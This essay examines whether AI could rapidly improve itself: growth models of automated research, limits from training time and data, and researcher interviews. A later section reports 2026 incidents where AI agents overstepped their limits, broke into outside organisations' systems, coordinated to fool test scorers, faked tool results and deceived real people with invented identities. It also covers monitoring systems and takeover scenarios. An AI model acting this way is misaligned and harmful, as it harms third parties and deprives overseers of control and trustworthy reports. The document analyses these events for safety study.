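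The limit of ten holds only while the share of human work stays at 10%. If the share falls to 1%, the limit rises to a hundred. Tom Davidson, who also led the 2023 study of scaffolding, worked out the consequences with three co-authors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). As Chan and colleagues summarise it, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. This result shows what is mathematically possible, but Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain or how much they would slow the rest.

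Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, tries to supply some numbers in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His model covers software alone and divides AI research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α. However much AI labour is available, research output cannot exceed what the human researchers could produce unaided multiplied by

[1 ÷ (1 − α)]^(1/(1 − σ)).

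Here σ measures how well different research tasks can replace one another. When no task can replace another, σ is 0, and a human share of 10% gives the tenfold limit again. At Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold, because plenty of one kind of work partly makes up for a shortage of another.

In this model, AI never does all the research, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough and the work each computer does on already automated tasks also grows fast enough. People become the bottleneck if AI takes over their tasks too slowly. If the work done per computer doesn't grow, the company spreads the same computers over more and more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour.

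Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, and the lengths of the 96 tasks behind them, to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work, so if humans still did 10% of the work, their share would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two. He holds the supply of computers fixed, so he counts only the 46% of the horizon's growth that he attributes to better software.

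Both conditions take the same form as r, the returns to research effort, and both values must exceed 1. The value is 3.45 for taking over tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and describe the past. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the draws, which suggests that tasks resistant to automation are not the main obstacle. The model also leaves out computing for experiments and training, so limits on either could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold.

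The calculation depends on an assumption that may not be true, that the work people still do consists of longer versions of the work models already do. Ord (2026), of Oxford University, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model's METR time horizon could rise to infinity just because the model had become perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Choosing a promising line of research, which the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed to do, may require a different skill from finishing a long programming job. If so, people could still have to do much more than 40% of their remaining work after the horizon doubles.

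### Training time

A company has to finish training a new model before using it as a researcher, and Chan and colleagues report that a training run can now take three months or more. If each generation needs a full training run of that length, there can be at most four generations a year. In the moratorium essay's illustrative timetable, the second successor arrives after 3 days and the third after 10 hours. Training would have to be about 30 times as fast for the second and over 200 times as fast for the third, even if nobody spent any time on research in between.

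A fixed training time limits how much the loop gains from speeding up the other steps. Suppose a generation now takes nine months of research followed by three months of training. If automated researchers did the research a hundred times as fast, each generation would take about 3.1 months instead of 12, so the loop would run not quite four times as fast.

Chan and colleagues describe two ways round this. A company can keep improving a finished model through further training and better scaffolding, which is much quicker than starting again. It can also use more efficient methods to train a model of the same ability in less time. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the company can produce an equally good model in a tenth of the time or a better one in the same time, but not both. To make a tenfold advance and also cut training time to a tenth, it needs a hundredfold gain in efficiency.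 Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

Ord makes the time it takes to go round the loop once, which he calls the generation time, the centre of his analysis. The formulas in the previous section treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. Real improvements come in steps. Let Tₙ be the length of step n, and ΔAₙ the gain in ability at the end of it. Ability can grow without limit before some fixed date only if

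T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The 24.5 days in the moratorium essay's timetable are a sum of the first kind, which stays finite only because the waits keep shrinking towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a similar calculation in 1985 for computers that design faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, then six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. If every step must take at least some minimum time, however short, ability remains finite at any given date.

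A minimum training time for each generation slows an explosion only if the improvement from one generation to the next is also limited. Suppose ability starts at 1 and the gain at each step is the square of the current level. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity after one unit of time. In steps of fixed length, ability stays finite but still rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. At three months per step, that takes a year.

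Ord thinks the loop probably has a minimum length. Some loops take seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffolding, but these affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself changes. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machinery takes decades. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up as automation shortened the loop, then continue at a faster but steady percentage rate once the loop could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

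### Data

The leading models have already used much of the text people have put on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also be unable to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

Reinforcement learning partly removes this limit in mathematics, programming and much of AI engineering, because every attempt that a computer can check also produces new data. But in biology, laboratory tests of a drug proposed by a model may take months or years, and the results can be noisy. Adding more automated researchers would produce proposals faster than laboratories could test them.

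So the lack of data probably narrows what the loop produces more than it slows the loop. A company could end up with models far better than people at making software more efficient but ordinary at medicine or running a business. Ord makes a similar point about efficiency, which is that even unlimited computing power might not make today's methods work in areas where no clear procedure can judge the answers.

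This would give people some protection, but unevenly. Skill at breaking into computers could improve along with AI engineering, while some defenses, such as making and distributing vaccines, could still be limited by how fast factories and clinics work.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about how AI might automate AI research, what could get in the way and what the risks were. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August and September 2025, after 182 researchers had been invited. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

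Participants raised computing power as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. A doctoral student said this could be hard to learn because most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Even experts with decades of experience, the student added, struggle to recognise the exceptions in advance.

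Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but technical doubts that growth would be explosive came up in 16 interviews. These findings are consistent if many researchers think an explosion is unlikely but serious enough to worry about. The most common reason for concern, raised in 18 interviews, was that faster AI research would make every other AI risk worse, which could happen without an explosion.

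People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. One academic said that colleagues who raise the subject risk looking like cranks.

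Participants also disagreed about what companies would do with scarce computers. Participants in ten interviews suggested that a model able to do AI research would be worth more to a company if used internally than if offered to customers. Participants in another ten argued that companies need revenue and cannot afford to hold back their best models. If the first view is right, a company short of computers for experiments would use the ones that had been serving customers, which would give it a single large boost.

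The interviews are better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how common those views are. Field and colleagues found participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and through personal recommendations, and most people they invited did not take part. One researcher developed the categories alone, and Anthropic's model Claude did some of the sorting. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic, and they provide no estimate of how long a takeoff would last.

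### From years to months

Most numerical estimates of speed start from r. Tadepalli lists several estimates of r, which differ mainly in the kind of software they draw on. Besides Ho and Whitfill's, they include one from Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and one that Ege Erdil and two co-authors derived from chess programs in 2024. The formula from the previous section converts these values into times, again assuming full automation, a fixed supply of computers and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

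| Source | Evidence | r, with its range | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Same, at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 15 months | 11 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 30 months | 13 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 37 months | 10 months |
| Tadepalli | mainly the computing needed to run models | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 7.6 years | 12 months |
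| Erdil and co-authors | chess programs | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | never | 4.7 years |

At the bottom of every range except Ho and Whitfill's for language models, progress fades instead of accelerating. At the top, the time to reach a tenfold pace is mostly between 10 and 13 months. A larger r could not shorten this much, because doubling the researchers at most halves the time to the next doubling. Even with an infinite r, reaching a tenfold pace would take about eight months.

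For the loop to take a few months instead of years, research must already be much faster when it starts. Full automation might be enough to cause that speed-up, by suddenly adding the equivalent of millions of researchers. If this made research ten times as fast at once, every time in the table would shrink to a tenth. At Ho and Whitfill's central value for language models, the next tenfold increase would take about six weeks, and progress would then be a hundred times as fast as today. In a comment on *The AI explosion might never happen*, an OpenAI employee treated a tenfold speed-up as roughly the minimum that human-level AI would bring. At the time, tools like ChatGPT were barely speeding up the work, so this was a judgement about systems that nobody had tried.

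Such a head start is possible only if the automated researchers have enough computers for experiments. At σ = 0.5, millions of automated researchers would only double research output. A shortage of computers would therefore affect the head start more than any other part of the forecast, and the estimates of σ are too poor to show whether the head start would happen.

The workforce could also keep growing quickly at the present rate of improvement. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability. If a company could run proportionally more researchers as the price fell, their number would grow 100-fold in between eight months and two years. But part of that fall comes from better chips, which would not help if the company's computers stayed the same.

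The date of automation matters too. Davidson also published a model of takeoff in 2023 that people can run with their own assumptions. According to another comment on *The AI explosion might never happen*, the model gives a fast takeoff under almost any settings if human-level AI arrives in the 2020s, but leaves the speed very uncertain if takeoff happens in the 2030s or later. This is plausible because an early arrival would mean that human-level AI needs relatively little computing power, so companies could run many copies at once and quickly make the remaining progress.

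*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, puts nearly the whole takeoff into one year. In the summary that Field and colleagues gave their participants, AI starts 2027 able to perform research tasks under human direction, then carries out open-ended research by itself, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow. OpenAI's "research intern" of September 2026 roughly matches the starting point, which supports the scenario's forecast of when automation would begin. It provides little evidence about how fast the later stages would follow, because the scenario's timeline requires agents to move from assigned tasks to open-ended research within months, and agents are still weakest at open-ended research.

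### Days or hours

The fastest version of the argument needs much more than this. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, which argues against it, describes a system that goes from the ability of one person to that of a civilisation within days or hours. The formulas can produce such speeds if they run for long enough. At a hundred times today's pace, a year's progress takes less than four days, and the formulas set no limit on the pace.

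But that extrapolates far beyond any evidence. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year. They add that the models eventually predict infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware speed is limited. A takeoff within days would also need experiments that finish in minutes, training runs hundreds of times shorter than today's, and almost no work left for people. None of the numerical estimates gives evidence for all of these at once. A takeoff lasting some months needs only a high r, a large head start and improvements that do not wait for full training runs, and the available data can't exclude that combination.

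Research might also become dangerously fast without an explosion. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and then never speeds it up again. Each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. If a government took two years to pass a law, the systems it was responding to would be twenty years behind by that measure.

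## What have models done with the control they were given?

The argument's fourth assumption is that at some point models won't do what their operators want. Rapid progress would be much less dangerous if they always did. In 2023, people judged this assumption almost entirely on theory. In 2026, agents broke into other organisations' computers several times without their operators intending it. These incidents are direct evidence of what agents do with the control they are given, and less clear evidence of why they do it.

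### Why a model might disobey

Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better with more money, computers and access, and it will achieve nothing further once someone switches it off. Systems with very different goals should therefore tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody designed them to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

Suppose an agent can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we give each of the ten outcomes a value at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is better for nine out of ten possible goals. With N outcomes open to an agent that stays on, the share is

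N ÷ (N + 1).

Money and access make N larger, so most random goals would also favour acquiring them.

Developers don't choose goals at random, though. A language model first learns from human writing, which is full of people who ask permission, keep promises and leave when asked. Its developers then train it to follow instructions, including an instruction to stop. If the training works, the model gives a low value to any outcome it could reach only by defying its operators, so the number of such outcomes no longer matters. The calculation therefore can't show that a trained model will seek power, and at most it suggests what to expect where the training has failed.

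Reinforcement learning makes such failures more likely. If a scorer checks only whether the model finished its task, a model that exceeded its authority earns as much reward as one that didn't. A model can also start gathering resources because they help with an assigned task, even if it has no goal of its own. It would then have no reason to keep them once the task is over. An agent seeking lasting power would gather more resources than its task required, try to keep them afterwards and resist people who tried to stop it.

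### The test of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, to test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. The testers put early versions of GPT-4 in a loop that let them run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of themselves. They told the model it was running on a cloud server and asked it to plan how to gain power and become hard to shut down. They then tested it on parts of such a plan, including setting up a language model on a new server, tricking a particular person into revealing a password and hiring people online.

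GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. It did persuade a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. This showed that GPT-4 could lie to get a task done. But a researcher had helped it, so the episode didn't show that it could survive on its own.

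The testers did not have the final version of the model and had not trained it for these tasks, so the test may have understated its ability. They had also told the model to seek power, so the test provided no evidence about whether it would do so without being asked.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested whether newer models can copy themselves. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's 2025 review found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Copying itself would be harder for a model outside a laboratory, where hosting companies require payment and close suspicious accounts. The model would also need access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, which its developer has strong reasons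 to protect.

### 1,200 agents and a message board

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed independent account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, though most appear to have small gaps and some may end too early.

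The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. Each had to obtain a secret text, called a flag, from a program by using one specified flaw. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. It had switched off the cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model noted for its persistence, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

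Between 30% and 40% of the test's programs were probably impossible to break into through the specified flaw. On 8 July an agent assigned one of these programs found it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software, and asked for help. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. They soon worked out how to produce the right flag for any task, but they expected a scorer to read their records and disqualify them for using the wrong method. So hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool the scorer, and one agent assigned much of the work.

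On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet. Agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked from other records of the test stored on the site. About 700 of them joined the attack and reached private datasets, database records and code. Wijk and colleagues believe the whole effort was based on a mistake, because OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the records and the agents could have just submitted their flags.

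Analysis software sorted the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| a solution, or other agents' records, from a private dataset | 89 |
| shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
| opportunistic exploration | 44 |
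| an assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| restarting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents interested in infrastructure and credentials come closest to what Bostrom's argument predicts, because such access is useful for almost any purpose. But Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully. Other behavior fits the prediction badly. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs so that the others could learn something about the scorer, whereas an agent that valued its own survival above everything else would have refused. One agent went ahead with such an experiment after another told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath".

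Many of the agents spent effort on a group project that nobody had assigned them, even when it could not help their own score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents worked together because the company had trained them to collaborate in some situations.

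The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of the test, but this rarely stopped them. One agent did decline to take part, and another vetoed a plan to e-mail a dataset's owner because it judged that this would be manipulating a real person. The agent that had proposed the e-mail accepted the veto. In the 1,300 or so records, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

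At least 96 records contain faked tool results. The ones that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small experiments, and the agents almost always reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people. This is somewhat reassuring, but the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the records. They could not rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of them. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack took part in it. A low rate of misconduct among separate agents may therefore be a poor guide to what a large group will do. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a one in a thousand chance of starting such a board, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and one board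 is enough if the other agents can find it.

OpenAI had an early clue on 4 July, when agents' heavy use of the shared store caused an outage. The company's security staff investigated before letting the tests resume on 7 July. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

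The end of the attack provides little evidence about whether agents would resist a shutdown. Most of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them, so they had no chance to react. Those still running when Hugging Face cut off their access mostly treated it as a technical fault. One waited for the service to recover, and another posted a note telling the others that its credentials no longer worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

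### Three organisations in Anthropic's records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, its model Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The task was again to find a flag, this time on a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and there was no internet access. But the internet connection was live, because Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests had misunderstood each other. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look.

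In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and instead attacked a real company with the same name. It took login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually concluded in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

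The third incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public website to get the fictional company to install it. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real computers ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

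To publish the package, Claude needed an account, which required an e-mail address, which required a phone number. When it couldn't find a free number, it tried several ways to get money to buy one, though nobody had told it to seek money. The power-seeking argument predicts this behavior. But all its attempts failed, and it went back to its task once it found an e-mail provider that didn't require a number, so what it showed was much weaker than a general tendency to seek resources.

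Anthropic saw no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal in any of the runs, and considers the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. That description is fair for a model that believed it was in a simulation, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising a real company. In two runs, though, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found all three within two days of starting its review on 23 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything.

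### Deceiving real people

The same month, AISI compared seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the agents had to break into the networks and find a protected piece of data. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

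Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Another agent left accounts and instructions online for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Resources that outlast a single run are a small step towards lasting power, although the agents used them only for the assigned task.

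AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, faulty prompts led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope, but agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to manipulate people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

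The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about unusual data leaving one of its machines, and they stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, partly because the volunteer refused the code and a member of the public, who was suspicious of it, opened it only in a secure environment. It remains unclear when, if ever, the agent understood that these people were real.

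Later simulations suggest that Mythos 5 was an extreme case rather than an exception. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published in November 2026, recreated the situation for several models and found that most of them sometimes carried out attacks of this kind, with Mythos 5 doing so most often. When models held back, their reasoning described the attack either as harmful or out of scope, or as difficult to carry out. A model that holds back only because an attack is difficult may go ahead when it becomes more capable.

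### Government systems

In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened both public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The confirmation does not establish who discovered the intrusion or what the agent's task or motive was, so the case can't help distinguish an overzealous agent from one with aims of its own.

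Other reports are even harder to use as evidence. In December, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentioned that an "AI-powered hack" had put some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days. That description would also fit a hack by criminals who used a model as a tool. That would be misuse, which the fourth assumption does not cover.

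### Does the next model behave better?

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a simulation modelled on the July incident. Most runs began with a summary of work the model had supposedly already done (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). This put the model in the middle of a long task, where the trouble in July had arisen. Another AI system simulated the outside world. AISI left OpenAI's cyber safeguards off and notes that they would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

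Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, more than four times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran its own test, also inspired by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The results point in opposite directions:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
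| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | not reported | 48% | 0% |

One possible explanation is that OpenAI corrected the particular behaviour that its test measures. Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, an online publication about AI, was not encouraged by the fall to about zero. It suggested to him that the company had patched specific problems without changing the tendencies behind them. The AISI result fits his suspicion, but the two tests used different situations, and a model can improve in one situation while getting worse in another.

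Completing an attack also takes skill. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and that Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. They would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, despite being equally inclined to attack. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often. But the first and fourth assumptions are linked, because a more capable model with the same tendency to disobey will complete more attacks.

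Astra was more cautious than the two older models in that it often asked for permission before attacking, which they never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Help Net Security also reports that when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

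How often agents break rules depends heavily on whether they have a legitimate way to succeed. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents on 30 security tasks that they could complete only by leaving the permitted area. Agents did so in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. These rates would greatly exaggerate misconduct in ordinary work, where most tasks can be completed within the rules. But people often give an agent a task without knowing whether it can be done, and an agent that fails honestly may be less useful to them than one that appears to succeed.

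### Overzealous agents or a bid for power?

Whether an overzealous agent is dangerous enough to support the argument depends partly on how control would be lost. The reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and the outside investigators describe agents that exceeded their authority in order to finish a task or help other agents cheat on one. None describes an agent that tried to keep running after its task was over or fought its operators for control. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out of its test environment.

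This is only weak evidence that models have no such tendency. Agents in a security test have a few hours or days to find a flag, so lasting power would be of little use to them. The testers also encouraged the conduct that occurred by telling agents to break into computers, sometimes with impossible tasks or false information about the internet. So the 2026 incidents show that models act against their operators' wishes, but not how often this happens in ordinary work, or that any model had an aim of its own.

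An overzealous agent would be enough for the direct route, even without a secret desire for power, if it had an open-ended task, access to critical systems and the skill to withstand attempts to remove it. The task matters because such an agent has a reason to prevent people from repairing the damage only until it finishes. Finding a flag may take only a day, but keeping a service running or making a company profitable has no natural end. An agent with a task like that could have as lasting a reason to resist interference as a model with a hidden ambition.

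Models are closer to having that skill than they were in 2023. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built to be hard to break into. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra gained the administrator access they were looking for in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computation. However, AISI had set the goal, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test also did not include keeping control of a real network while its owners try to take it back, which would be harder.

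The attempts to fool a scorer are more worrying than the break-ins on the self-improvement route, because companies judge whether a new model is capable and safe largely from test results. If research agents fake results to complete their assignments, an unsafe successor could look safe even though no agent intended that.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for a more deliberate version of this problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. This counts against the idea that models already resist attempts to make their successors safer. But the study appeared in April, before the summer's incidents, and an agent can spoil a safety test without meaning to, by finding an easier way to pass it.

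## Does gradual growth leave time to notice and correct mistakes?

The agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did limited damage, and their developers have since changed how they train and monitor models. An optimist can fairly call this a mistake that people noticed and corrected. The argument's fifth assumption is that at some point people will fail to notice and correct a mistake in time. Gradual growth is the main reason to doubt this, because people could learn from mildly dangerous models before more dangerous ones arrive.

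### Learning from small mistakes

In February 2023, shortly before it released GPT-4, OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a company should not wait to release anything until it has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. A company that waits may get only one chance to release such a system safely, whereas releasing a series of weaker systems exposes many of the same problems earlier, when a failure does little harm.

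Small steps also make checking easier. OpenAI planned to use models to help people evaluate the output of more complex models. A model can follow most of what a slightly stronger model does, but GPT-4 would be little help in checking GPT-6 Astra. Outside the company, a gradual transition would give people and governments time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy and write regulation.

This can work even if some things go wrong, but it requires people to learn things from failures that they could not have worked out beforehand, as they often do. For example, someone listing the dangers of AI in 2023 is unlikely to have predicted that agents would use a shared store of software as a message board and plan there how to fool a scorer that did not exist.

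OpenAI's later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the outlook behind the policy. The company used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can only practise for the moment by treating today's weak systems as more dangerous than they are. OpenAI says it did this when it initially withheld GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

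Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes the GPT-2 example. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that OpenAI was already learning step by step because it released GPT-2 in stages. If he is right, a gradual approach can include holding a model back, and is not an argument for releasing models quickly.

The best evidence that the approach works comes from OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack, which the company traced to its own agents only after it was over. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed records of the attack through an expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging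 Face. But the replay was an easy test, because the engineers already knew what the attack looked like.

A new escape on 20 September tested the system better. A research model had to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool didn't help, it exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the automatic stop failed and that staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had set a rule for its most serious alerts that staff must pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

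OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on OpenAI's test of unauthorised attacks but poorly on AISI's, which is a reason to take the warning seriously.

OpenAI also now expects to learn more before it releases a model to the public. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages: training and testing in closed environments, use by employees, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The July attack helps explain the emphasis on the earlier stages. Most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, so the public could not have discovered its faults first. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI had already said that it would significantly change its policy of continuous release if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted,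 and that it expected the last stages of the transition to be quick even if the start was slow.

### Disaster from ordinary models

A writer who posts as Max H accepted in March 2023 that growth would probably be gradual, but did not think this would prevent a catastrophe. The scenario in Max H's *Gradual takeoff, fast failure* goes roughly like this:

1. Developers improve their models while other programmers improve the software around them. Longer inputs, lower prices and faster replies all make chains of model calls more useful, even if the model is no cleverer.
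2. Somebody releases a model that is fairly harmless and well understood on its own.
3. A careless company or a single programmer uses some simple code to connect it to powerful tools, and gives it a hard task.
4. The system proves useful, so its owner gives it more tools, more computing power and longer to run.
5. Eventually it does something dangerous, just as any program in charge of a powerful system can have a bug.
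6. A keystroke might be enough to stop it, but not everyone who runs such a system will press the key before the damage is catastrophic.

The scenario involves no deception, desire for power or self-improving AI. Max H considers those dangers real but thinks a simpler system may wreck the world before they matter. This is a version of the direct route in which the disaster results from error rather than disobedience.

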